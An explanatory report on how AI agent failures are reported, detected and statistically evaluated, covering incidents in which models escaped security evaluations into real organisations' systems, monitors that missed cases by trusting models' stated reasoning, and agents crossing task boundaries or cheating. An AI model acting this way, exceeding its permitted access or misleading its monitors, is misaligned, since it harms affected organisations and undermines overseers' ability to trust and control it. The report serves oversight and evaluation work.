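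The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader than California's, because it includes serious harm to property. A deletion that destroyed irreplaceable records at a large institution might qualify, but one person's home folder probably wouldn't. Article 55 has applied since August 2025. Most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. A coding agent isn't normally a high-risk system, so Article 73 would seldom cover one.

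These deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so a developer that discovers a failure six months after it happened can still report it on time. The laws speed up disclosure to the authorities but don't limit how long detection takes.

The public will see little of what developers report. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them, and that neither American law requires public disclosure of incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of anonymised, combined figures from January 2027, but it will cover only extreme events, and SB 53 doesn't require it to include how much the models were used.

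## Failures found months later in stored records

A developer can hold a complete record of an agent's failure for months without knowing that anything went wrong. On 24 July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The earliest break-ins happened in April, and the transcripts had been in storage since then.

### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

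In these tests, an agent had to find a piece of information hidden in a simulated network. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the tests, had left a connection open. Neither company knew this until July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

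On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, and only because of that disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar behaviour by Claude. It stopped all its security tests that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. The incidents involved six runs. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the same organisation in four repeats of one test, and Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model accounted for one run each.

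On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations. The two organisations it initially reached had not noticed the break-ins, so neither could have complained or told a journalist.

Anthropic's routine checks were unlikely to catch anything so rare. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that before July the company generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact, but doesn't give the sample's size. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance. For a 95% chance, Anthropic would have had to review about 39% of the runs.

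A reviewer would also have needed to read far into the right transcript. The affected runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent worked on its intended target for roughly the first 1,800 of about 2,070 actions, so someone who checked only the first three-quarters would have found nothing wrong.

### The incident that the search missed

On 9 September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and disclosed a fourth incident. In July, it had relied on an AI agent to search the records quickly, and the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling files for an independent investigation by METR. In one run, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's systems.

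That record contained a clear sign of trouble. The agent had accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abandon it, but a fault in the harness kept the run going. The agent tried to give up seven more times.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team (the group that tests its models for dangerous abilities), as well as training tasks, logs from helper agents, and many evaluations unrelated to security. Anthropic first searched for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that had them. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

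Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it began its large scan of transcripts, and it had found the January case while preparing files for an outside investigator. The scan added evidence that there were few or no other incidents like them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* incorrectly reports that the scan was needed to find the four.

The scan's result also doesn't rule out milder cases. In August, Anthropic had reported finding several misconfigured test environments that models had taken advantage of, none of which led to harm outside the test. The records Anthropic lists come from testing and training, so the scan provides little evidence about what agents do for customers.

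Anthropic changed its explanation as well as its count during the extra weeks. In July, the company had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had apparently believed that everything they reached was simulated. By September, it thought it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results the agent had received during its run, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the model in the original run had clearly identified only about 1% that way.

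Anthropic now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning and partly to recklessness in pursuit of the task. Anthropic found the first three incidents in a day and published this account of them 47 days later.

### An incident found in about three days

The UK's AISI found its own incident much sooner. The test in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people began on 25 July, according to OpenAI (2026). On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving one of the test machines. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines (AISI, *Incident Report*).

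AISI dates the unsanctioned activity to 25–28 July, so detection came about three days after it began. An agent can do a great deal in that time. Willison (2026) describes a diagram in which the timeline of the most serious run spans 34.5 hours.

The alert led staff to one run. They found the rest by reviewing all 122 runs with automated scanning and expert reading. Agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. AISI says the alert came from general network monitoring, because it had no monitoring designed to watch this evaluation as it ran.

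Anthropic has published only the months of its early incidents, so their detection lags are ranges:

| Incident | When it happened | When staff found it | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | 6 to 8 months |
| Earliest of the three that Anthropic found in July | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 85 to 114 days |
| Others from the July search | April 2026 or later | 24 July 2026 | At most 114 days |
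| AISI's test | From 25 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | About 3 days |

The lag also depends on who had to learn of the incident for it to count as found. AISI knew on 28 July, but OpenAI learned of its model's part in the incident on 3 August, when AISI told it.

A table like this makes detection look faster than it is, because it can include only failures that someone has found. Failures in stored records that no one has read yet may have the longest lags. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour, which could add older cases to the table.

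### Why the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use

Six affected runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. Even if the runs were independent, chance alone would make that rate uncertain by a factor of two or three in either direction. But four of the six were repeats of the same test with the same model, so they weren't independent. Counting the three incidents instead of the six runs gives about one incident per 47,000 runs.

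The choice of denominator changes the rate far more. Dividing the seven known runs by all 481 million transcripts would give a rate of about 1 in 69 million, nearly 3,000 times lower. But that total includes a huge number of records in which the agent lacked a security task, internet access, or both. Even the 141,006 are only runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. BTW Media similarly objects to calculating a failure rate from them, because the runs differ in model, test, configuration and date.

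A more useful denominator would be the number of runs in which the connection was open and the agent couldn't easily reach its intended target. Anthropic hasn't published that number.

AISI's figures show how much the setting matters. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs (8%), about 1,900 times Anthropic's crude rate. AISI had deliberately given every agent internet access, and the task was hard. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task's limits.

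The same model can misbehave at very different rates in different tests. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%). In a simulation that Anthropic later built to recreate such incidents, it took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Anthropic cautions that the software running the simulation is designed to draw out bad behaviour.

Comparisons between models within one test are more informative, though AISI's numbers are small. GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions in 1 of its 35 runs. If it were as likely to do so as Mythos 5 and all the runs were independent, it would have had at most one of the ten affected runs only about 2% of the time. But the runs may not have been independent, because some agents used things earlier agents had left online, so one agent's misbehaviour could make another's more likely. The other five models had no affected runs, but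 they had only 44 runs between them. By the rule of three, their combined rate could still be as high as 7%.

Break-ins should be much rarer in ordinary use than in these tests. The testers had asked the agents to attack something, which most people who use an agent to write software never do. The testers had also switched off safeguards that released models normally have, and Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its three July incidents.

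The tendency to push past limits may extend beyond security work. Anthropic also gave models simulated software and data tasks that they couldn't complete without crossing a boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15%, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. A user's risk depends on how often real tasks put an agent in that position, which none of these tests measured.

### What decides how long a failure stays hidden

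A developer can't find an old failure if it hasn't kept the record. Anthropic could identify the January run in August because the full transcript still existed. In another case, a setting switched off the company's safety filters against biological weapons for about 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models from May 2025 to April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the same setting switched off the logging of suspicious traffic, so anyone looking for that traffic later would have had to search the raw transcripts.

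Stored records are of little use if nobody knows what to look for. Anthropic's search in July took a day once the company knew to check whether Claude had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed. For the previous three months, it had assumed Claude had not. Any legal reporting deadlines that applied would have started only in July.

Logs of security tests are especially hard to search without a precise question. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* points out that they are full of suspicious activity because the agents are supposed to be attacking something. Ordinary monitoring software flags much of this legitimate work. The real incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. To recognise one, a reviewer has to know which systems belonged to the exercise.

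People may also see a warning and not act on it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, an internal team noticed agents getting forbidden internet access around 26 May, and security alerts followed on 27 June and 5 July. The company detected the activity behind the break-in only on 19 July, and later accepted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

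Outsiders prompted several of the discoveries. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search, and Anthropic's findings led Irregular to carry out a wider review. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had been involved in an incident in the same test environment. ComplexDiscovery reports that a disclosure by Meta also traces back to Irregular's environments. Irregular regards the disclosures as one underlying problem, so counting them as separate failures of several companies' safeguards would overstate the number of faults.

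An outside investigator can also improve the records. When METR (2026) examined the Hugging Face incident with the research group Redwood Research, it noted gaps in the transcripts OpenAI had supplied, and OpenAI then provided a fuller set in mid-August. Similarly, Anthropic's staff found the company's fourth incident because preparing files for someone else made them check what they had.

### How missed cases change the estimate

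Suppose a search finds six affected runs among 141,006, and tests have shown that it finds 80% of such cases. The best estimate of the true number is 6 / 0.8, or 7.5, which raises the estimated rate from 1 in 23,500 to 1 in 18,800. On average, such a search would miss 1.5 cases, and the chance that it missed none is only about 22%.

An 80% search therefore changes the estimate less than the luck of the draw does. A much worse search would change it a great deal:

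| Share of cases the search finds | Estimated affected runs | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| 80% | 7.5 | 1 in 18,800 |
| 50% | 12 | 1 in 11,750 |
| 20% | 30 | 1 in 4,700 |

A search can miss a failure because it doesn't cover the relevant record or because it covers the record but doesn't identify the failure. If it covers 90% of the relevant records and identifies 89% of the failures in them, it finds about 80% of all the failures. Both kinds of miss make the total too low. Failing to identify failures also makes the rate among the covered records too low, but that rate may still be right if the search only left records out. Anthropic's search in July left records out, and the company hasn't said how many, so nobody outside it can calculate a new rate that includes the January run.

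Anthropic took one of the monitors it uses to check stored records and tested it on the three incidents from July. The monitor would have caught two of them but probably missed the one involving Mythos 5, the incident that worries Anthropic most. It flagged only about 1% of that agent's actions because it relied on the model's written reasoning and wrongly judged that the systems were simulated. When researchers showed it only the instructions, actions and results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

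The monitor caught the research model's run partly because the model had realised, and stated, that its target was real. A search that depends on such statements will work worst on agents that never make them.

Developers often publish what a search found without saying how much the search would miss. In a study of AI agents doing research, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 check about 1,600 transcripts for cheating, and the model found attempts in 39 of them, or 2.4%. The company was "cautiously optimistic" that the search had found most of the attempts. If it found 80% of the transcripts with cheating, the true rate would be about 3%, and if it found half, the rate would be nearly 5%.

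A developer can measure the miss rate by planting records of known failures among the others and counting how many the search finds. A search that finds 80% of failures would find all 14 planted ones only 4% of the time, so finding all 14 is good evidence that the search finds more than 80%. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents, which is much weaker evidence, because a search that finds only 47% of incidents would find all four about one time in twenty. Staff also knew about those four when they designed the scan, so it was more likely to find them than incidents they hadn't thought of.

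Without planted cases, a developer can run two independent searches of the same records and compare them. Suppose one finds 8 failures, the other finds 10, and 6 appear in both. The first search found 60% of the second's failures, so if it also found about 60% of all failures, the total is about 13, one more than the 12 the two searches found between them. Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of animal populations. It works only if the failures one search misses are no harder than average for the other to find. Two searches that use the same model to read the transcripts would probably miss many of the same failures, which would make the estimate too low.

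## What a fair evaluation window requires

An evaluation window is the period and amount of use over which someone observes a model before judging it. People usually describe a window in days, but the number of days means little without the number of tasks. A firm that runs 200 tasks a day completes 6,000 in a month. If none of them ends in lost data, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of data loss at 1 in 2,000. A developer whose users run 2 million tasks a day would see 60 million in the same month, and if none of those ended in lost data, the limit would be 1 in 20 million.

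A fair evaluation window needs enough calendar time as well as a large amount of use, because some failures take time to appear. Ten thousand agents working around the clock would log a million hours in just over four days, but none of them would have finished a week-long job. For the most safety-critical railway equipment, the standard EN 50129 recommends both a million hours of operation and at least two years' experience, as quoted in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015).

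A fair plan starts with the number of tasks and the follow-up time, and works out the days from them:

days = (tasks needed ÷ tasks per day) + follow-up time

Researchers have paid little attention to how long evidence about an agent stays valid. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and found that 105 dealt mainly with behaviour and only 14 with validity over time.

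### What to settle before the count begins

The model and harness versions have to stay fixed, because a change to either can alter the results. Xingyu Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites an experiment in which formatting changes that preserved a prompt's meaning shifted the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points. Reviewers may also test a version that customers never receive. Early testers of GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol complained of unproductive loops and of tasks that ended too soon. OpenAI believes some of these testers missed last-minute improvements, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

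The evaluator needs counts of tasks and hours for each permission setting, because a total across all settings would hide a failure that occurs only in full-access mode. Failure counts that don't account for exposure can also rank systems in the wrong order. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) shows this with records of self-driving cars in California. Over two years, Waymo's cars left autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but the rate per 1,000 miles was 0.083 for Waymo and 0.593 for Zoox.

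Evaluators should define failures and their severity before they see any results. Otherwise, they can decide afterwards that an awkward case doesn't count. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, adapt a four-level scale from a military safety standard:

| Level | Their definition | What it might mean for deleted data |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Compromises the whole process | A live database and its backups are gone |
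| 2. Critical | Gives materially wrong results | A user permanently loses a day's work |
| 3. Marginal | Leaves degraded but usable results | The user restores everything from a backup |
| 4. Negligible | Has minimal effect | The agent deletes a temporary file it should have kept |

The previous model should run alongside the new one on matched tasks, because a change in the mix of work can look like a change in the model. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. Its overall score would be 87% for a user with 90% of questions of the first type, but 59% for a user with 90% of the second.

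Follow-up has to last longer than the longest task, with extra time for damage to be discovered. The evaluator should also state how they search for failures and how many the search misses, which they can measure by planting known failures.

Finally, someone other than the developer needs access to the records of both failures and exposure, because a developer can choose which figures to publish.

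### A plan for one question

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model destroys data twice as often as the old one in full-access mode. Nobody has published the real rate, so this example assumes that the old model destroys data in 1 of every 10,000 full-access tasks. Users run 2 million tasks a day, 2% of them (40,000) in full-access mode. The developer randomly assigns each full-access task to one of the two models, so each model gets about 20,000 a day. Most users will then have tasks assigned to both models, which reduces the effect of their individual files and habits on the comparison.

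| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per model if the search finds every deletion | The formula for comparing two rates | 235,000 |
| Tasks per model if it finds 80% | 235,000 ÷ 0.8 | 294,000 |
| Days of new tasks | 294,000 ÷ 20,000 | 15 |
| Follow-up | 7 days for the longest job and 7 for damage to surface | 14 |
| Length of the window | 15 + 14 | 29 days |

The length of the window depends heavily on how often the old model is assumed to have destroyed data. If it did so in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, two days of new tasks would be enough, and the window would last 16 days, nearly all of it follow-up. If the rate were 1 in 100,000, collecting the tasks would take 147 days and the whole window would last 161.

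Somebody also has to check the results. If an automated search wrongly flags 1% of clean tasks, it will flag about 5,900 of them, along with about 70 real deletions. At ten minutes per record, reading them all would take about 1,000 hours.

The plan would also harm some users. The old model would destroy data in about 29 of its tasks and the new one in about 59, so about 30 users would lose data that the old model would have left alone. The developer could avoid this by running copies of the tasks on disposable machines. This would cost about $1.9 million for the two models, at the $3.26 per task that Artificial Analysis measured for GPT-6 Astra. The copies would also have to reproduce users' files and accounts well enough for the same mistakes to occur.

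### What a small firm can still learn

A firm that runs 200 tasks a day, all in full-access mode, could give each model 100. It would need 2,940 days, or about eight years, to complete the same plan. In a quarter, each model would run 9,000 tasks, and even if the firm found every deletion, it could reliably detect only a difference of roughly twelvefold or more.

A firm can learn more by asking easier questions. If it gave the new model all its work for 90 days and found no deletions, the upper limit on the deletion rate would be 1 in 6,000, or 1 in 4,800 if its search finds only 80% of deletions. That may be low enough for a firm with good backups.

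The firm can also count a more common warning sign, such as an attempt to delete something outside the project folder, which its software can log and block. If the old model does this in 1% of tasks and the new one in 2%, the firm will usually detect the difference after about 2,300 tasks per model, which takes 23 days. The firm can use this result to compare the risk of data loss only if the model that makes more attempts would also destroy more data.

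A test with planted data is faster still. In OpenAI's version, GPT-5.5 overwrote the data in 12% of runs. The firm would need only about 160 runs per model, or less than two days' work, to detect a doubling of that rate. This would compare how the models behave when data is at risk, but it wouldn't measure how often data is at risk at the firm.

A hundred such firms could pool their counts and collect enough tasks for the original plan in about a month. They would have to agree on definitions first and use the same versions and settings.

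The firm may not need an exact comparison to make its own decision. At 1 or 2 deletions per 10,000 tasks, it should expect two to four deletions a quarter, and either rate is a good reason to keep backups and turn on the sandbox.

### Looking at the results every day

A team that runs the 29-day plan will want to check the counts daily so it can stop early if the new model is doing badly, but an ordinary statistical test is designed for only one look at the data. Each further look raises the chance of finding a "significant" difference where none exists. With the usual 5% threshold, that chance is about 19% after ten evenly spaced looks at the accumulating results and about 32% after fifty. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) describes this as a general problem with monitoring AI systems that run continuously.

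A sequential test solves this problem, and it is easiest to understand as a series of bets. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the new model is worse. The stake grows by a third whenever the new model causes the next deletion and shrinks by a third whenever the old model does.

Both models run the same number of tasks, so if they are equally reliable, the next deletion is equally likely to come from either. This makes the bet fair, because gains and losses cancel out on average. A gambler who makes only fair bets and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning 1 into 20. If the evaluator raises the alarm when the stake reaches 20, the risk of a false alarm is at most 5%, however often they check. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies the same rule to audits in which the auditor chooses new tests along the way.

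Eleven deletions in a row by the new model would raise the alarm. If the new model's rate is double the old one's, the test needs about 55 detected deletions on average to raise the alarm, or about 11 days of tasks. If the rate is ten times as high, 14 deletions are usually enough, and they would occur in the first day's tasks. For a doubled rate, the sequential test is a few days faster than the fixed plan, mainly because it looks only for a worse model, while the fixed plan looks for a difference in either direction. Its main advantage is that it detects a large increase quickly.

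Once the old model is no longer available, a developer can compare the new one with a reference failure rate recorded in advance. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives a method. Let p₀ be the reference rate and r a higher rate. The evaluator keeps a separate stake for each of many values of r, multiplying it by r/p₀ after a failure and by (1 − r)/(1 − p₀) after a task with no failure. The evaluator raises an alarm when the average stake reaches 20.

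If p₀ is 1 in 10,000 and r is 2 in 10,000, each failure doubles the stake, and 10,000 clean tasks shrink it by about 63%. Six failures in the first 10,000 tasks would therefore trigger the alarm if the evaluator used only this value of r.

If the model is no worse than the reference, its chance of failing on the next task must never exceed p₀, whatever has happened so far. The tasks don't have to be independent to meet this condition, but failures that cluster within one user's tasks would break it. Counting at most one deletion per user reduces this problem.

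Users notice some damage late, so yesterday's tasks look cleaner than last month's. The evaluator should therefore count a task only after its 14-day follow-up has ended, which delays every alarm by 14 days. They could also run a separate, faster alarm that counts only damage visible within a day.

### Tracking failures and repairs

A team can use an evaluation window to fix failures as well as to compare two models. Pan and colleagues propose that AI agent developers adopt a routine from reliability engineering called FRACAS (failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system). A team using it defines in advance what counts as a failure, and records each one with the amount of use, the software versions, the tools and the permissions. It then finds the cause, makes a repair, and compares the failure rate before and after. A repair can be a new system prompt, a stricter permission check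 or a retrained model.

If the repairs work, failures should become less frequent, and a reliability-growth model describes how quickly. In one of the best known, the Goel–Okumoto model, the expected number of failures after an amount of use t is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Here a is the total number of failures the system would produce if people used it indefinitely, and b sets how quickly they appear. Suppose an agent fails 20 times in its first 100,000 tasks, 12 times in the next 100,000, and 7 times in the 100,000 after that. Fitting the curve to these counts gives a value of about 50 for a and a prediction of about 4 failures in the next 100,000 tasks. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) connects this family of models to agents' step-by-step records.

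The forecast assumes that repairs don't create new faults and that people keep using the agent in the same way. The first assumption doesn't hold for a new model, because its training may have introduced faults that the old model didn't have. The second would also fail if the July publicity about GPT-5.6 Sol led people to stop using full-access mode, as it may have.

The number of repairs is a poor measure of progress. Zhao recalls a classic study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred of these faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

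A falling failure rate can also be partly luck. In the California records, Pony AI's rate fell by about 14% a month and Cruise's by 7%. Waymo's fell by 2%, but Pan and colleagues could not distinguish this from no change after allowing for how unevenly the events were spread. In such a case, they advise continuing to monitor rather than reporting progress.

### When the reviewers change

Measuring progress over months also requires reviewers to stay consistent. In an October deployment study in *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) analysed Zara, an agent that conducts live video job interviews for the recruiting firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings on nine aspects of the interview, such as its structure and the agent's response time.

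The average score rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. But a second reviewer had joined in late May and scored about half of each later batch. On the same batches, this reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer's. After adjusting for this difference, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent's score had risen by 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period, and that the stricter scoring had hidden almost all of this improvement.

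The first reviewer scored recordings in every batch, which made it possible to separate differences between reviewers from changes in the agent. That reviewer's scores alone also rose steadily. If the firm had replaced one reviewer with the other, nobody could have told whether the new reviewer was stricter or the agent was worse.

The second reviewer was stricter about some things but flagged fewer critical failures, such as dropped sessions, so the raw critical-failure rate overstated the agent's improvement. Critical failures in fact rose to a peak of 6.3% in early May, after a large update in April, then fell to 2.5% in August. A single adjustment for strictness would have been wrong for some of the measures.

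The firm's support tickets offer a partial check. Complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to complaints about technical problems. Tickets are independent of the reviewers but depend on who chooses to complain, and the firm was drawing more of its candidates from new sources that summer. Zhang and Esposito treat the tickets as evidence of the direction of change, not its size. They also can't say whether the evaluations caused the improvement, because there was no comparable agent that had not been evaluated.

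An evaluator can avoid the problem by having two reviewers score some of the same recordings in every batch. The same precaution applies when a new version of a language model takes over the scoring.

The study also estimated how quickly an evaluation goes out of date. After about five weeks without a new evaluation or a logged update, the firm could no longer have told whether the agent had changed by as much as it did after its largest update. The estimate is very uncertain (1 to 21 weeks), and much of it rests on one jump in late May that the firm's change log doesn't explain. The firm may have changed a setting without logging it, its supplier may have changed the model without changing its name, or the mix of candidates may have shifted.

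### When the next model arrives first

The strongest practical objection to a fair evaluation window is that developers may replace a model before anyone can complete one. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, Google launched four models in seven weeks: Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, Carbon on 10 November, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November. Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Google had also released four of its smaller Flash models between May and early September.

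OpenAI went a little longer between releases of its main models. GPT-5.6 Sol came out on 9 July, GPT-6 Astra 56 days later, and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after that, on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

| Model | Days until the next one | Does a 29-day window fit? | Does a 161-day window fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56 | Yes | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75 | Yes | No |
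| Gemini 4 Argon, in the Gemini app | 49 | Yes | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | 7 | No | No |

The objection is therefore weak for a large developer looking for a doubling of a 1-in-10,000 failure. It is much stronger for rarer failures and for almost anyone with less data. A late result still has some value, because businesses may keep using an older model and the old model's rate is a baseline for the next one. If the developer knew that rate exactly, it would need about 125,000 tasks on the new model, with a search that finds 80% of deletions. At 40,000 full-access tasks a day, that would take just over three days. However, the two models would no longer run side by side, so a change in users' work could distort the comparison.

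Some evaluators would also pool evidence from related versions. The value of the older evidence depends on how sure they are that the new version is no worse. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered a self-driving car moving from winter to summer conditions. They assumed 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then counted as much as about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving added less and less. The limit on how much winter driving can add depends on the assessor's starting beliefs, including the remaining 10% of doubt, which winter driving cannot remove.

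The car's software stayed the same in that example, so a new AI model is a harder case. An older study, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), considers replacing version A of a self-driving system with version B. To claim with 95% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, assessors need version A to drive 69 million miles without a death. Even if A has done this and the assessors are 80% confident that B is safer than A, B needs 170 million miles of its own.

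This seeming paradox arises because the assessors had separate engineering reasons to trust A, but for B they had only the belief that it was probably better than A. A's miles count fully as evidence for B only if the assessors are certain that B is no worse.

Pooling is also unsuitable for the question in the worked plan, because it assumes that both models fail at the same rate, which is what the evaluator is trying to check. Suppose an old model destroyed data 10 times in 100,000 tasks, and a new one has done so twice in 10,000. The pooled rate is about 1 in 9,200, close to the old model's 1 in 10,000, but the new model's own rate is 1 in 5,000. Two failures could easily be bad luck, but if the rate really has doubled, pooling would make that hard to see.

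The type of failure can change as well. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) compared user-reported problems across successive versions of openly available models. The problems shifted from crashes to subtler errors in the models' output. A long record without crashes would have been little help in predicting those errors.

Pooling evidence from an older and a newer model is safest for parts of the system that haven't changed. If both models run in the same sandbox, evidence that the sandbox blocks commands outside the project folder largely carries over, though less so if the new model is better at finding ways around restrictions.

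### Testing before release or during it

OpenAI argues for releasing models in stages while monitoring them, because real use exposes failures that tests miss. Its internal pause supports this view, since the company's existing tests had not caught the failures that led to the pause.

Aircraft offer a precedent. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that an aircraft might make only 1,000 test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 series had made more than 62 million flights. No regulator could demand enough test flights to predict safety over that many flights. But at first the regulator only needs confidence in a small fleet for perhaps six months. If that fleet flies safely, its record provides evidence about the safety of a larger fleet over the next six months. Other researchers have since worked out the mathematics of this approach for self-driving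 cars and call it "confidence bootstrapping", according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026).

Other people want independent testing to come first. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the US Senate in May 2023 that AI needed a safety review before wide deployment, similar to the FDA's review of drugs. The main argument for this view is that early failures can harm people who never knowingly accepted the risk. Shumer chose to use GPT-5.6 Sol in full-access mode, but few users know a new model's risks on its first day, and bystanders have no choice. The matplotlib maintainer whom an agent attacked in a blog post had never agreed to test it, and neither had the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into.

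Releasing a model in stages can greatly reduce this harm. If users give it 2 million tasks a day and it ruins 1 in 10,000, a full release would ruin about 3,000 tasks in 15 days, while a release to 1% of users would ruin about 30. The smaller release would still cover 300,000 tasks, ten times the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. Independent testers could run that many tasks on disposable machines without harming any users, but they could study only the situations they were able to reproduce.

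Whether it is better to look for failures before release or during use depends on the failure. Testers can provoke known dangers, such as the deletion of a user's files, before release, so there is little excuse for using customers to find out how a model behaves in those situations. Failures that nobody has imagined, or that depend on unusual combinations of software, will mostly appear in use, so longer laboratory testing may add little.

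A staged release evaluates a model only if the results of each stage decide whether the next one begins. Stages that begin on fixed dates regardless of results only slow the launch. The developer should say in advance how many tasks each stage will include, which failures would stop it, and who outside the company can see the counts.

Pan and colleagues suggest a compromise that limits the agent's powers instead of the number of users. The developer would restrict early use to work that a person confirms, and would block irreversible actions until the safeguards had proved effective in real use. For a coding agent, this could mean releasing the model to everyone but withholding full-access mode during the first window. Users would lose some convenience, but the developer would still learn how often the agent tries to do something destructive. To learn how often full-access mode leads to real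 losses, the developer would then have to open that mode to a small group.

### After a day, a month and a quarter

On the worked plan's assumptions, an evaluator with full counts can say far more than the public can at each point:

| Time since release | With full counts and the old model running alongside | From public reports alone |
|---|---|---|
| A day | Whether the new model destroys data about ten times as often, for damage that shows within hours | That a failure is possible, if someone documents it well |
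| A month | Whether it destroys data twice as often, including in week-long jobs | Often the cause and the settings involved, but no rate |
| A quarter | Whether it destroys data 50% more often | Whether the developer has announced a fix, but still no rate |

After a day without bad reports, the fair statement is that nobody has yet described a serious failure, not that the model is safe.

After a month, a developer that followed the plan could compare two versions in a specific setting, for example, "In full-access mode, version 2 destroyed data about twice as often as version 1." The developer should publish the range of uncertainty with that comparison. A firm that runs 200 tasks a day could report only how its own 6,000 tasks went.

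Even a quarter is too short to detect a 10% increase. That would take more than two years at the assumed rate of use, and by then the developer would have replaced both models several times. Some damage will also go unnoticed for longer than a quarter, like the oversized cloud database that its owner discovered from a bill after six months.
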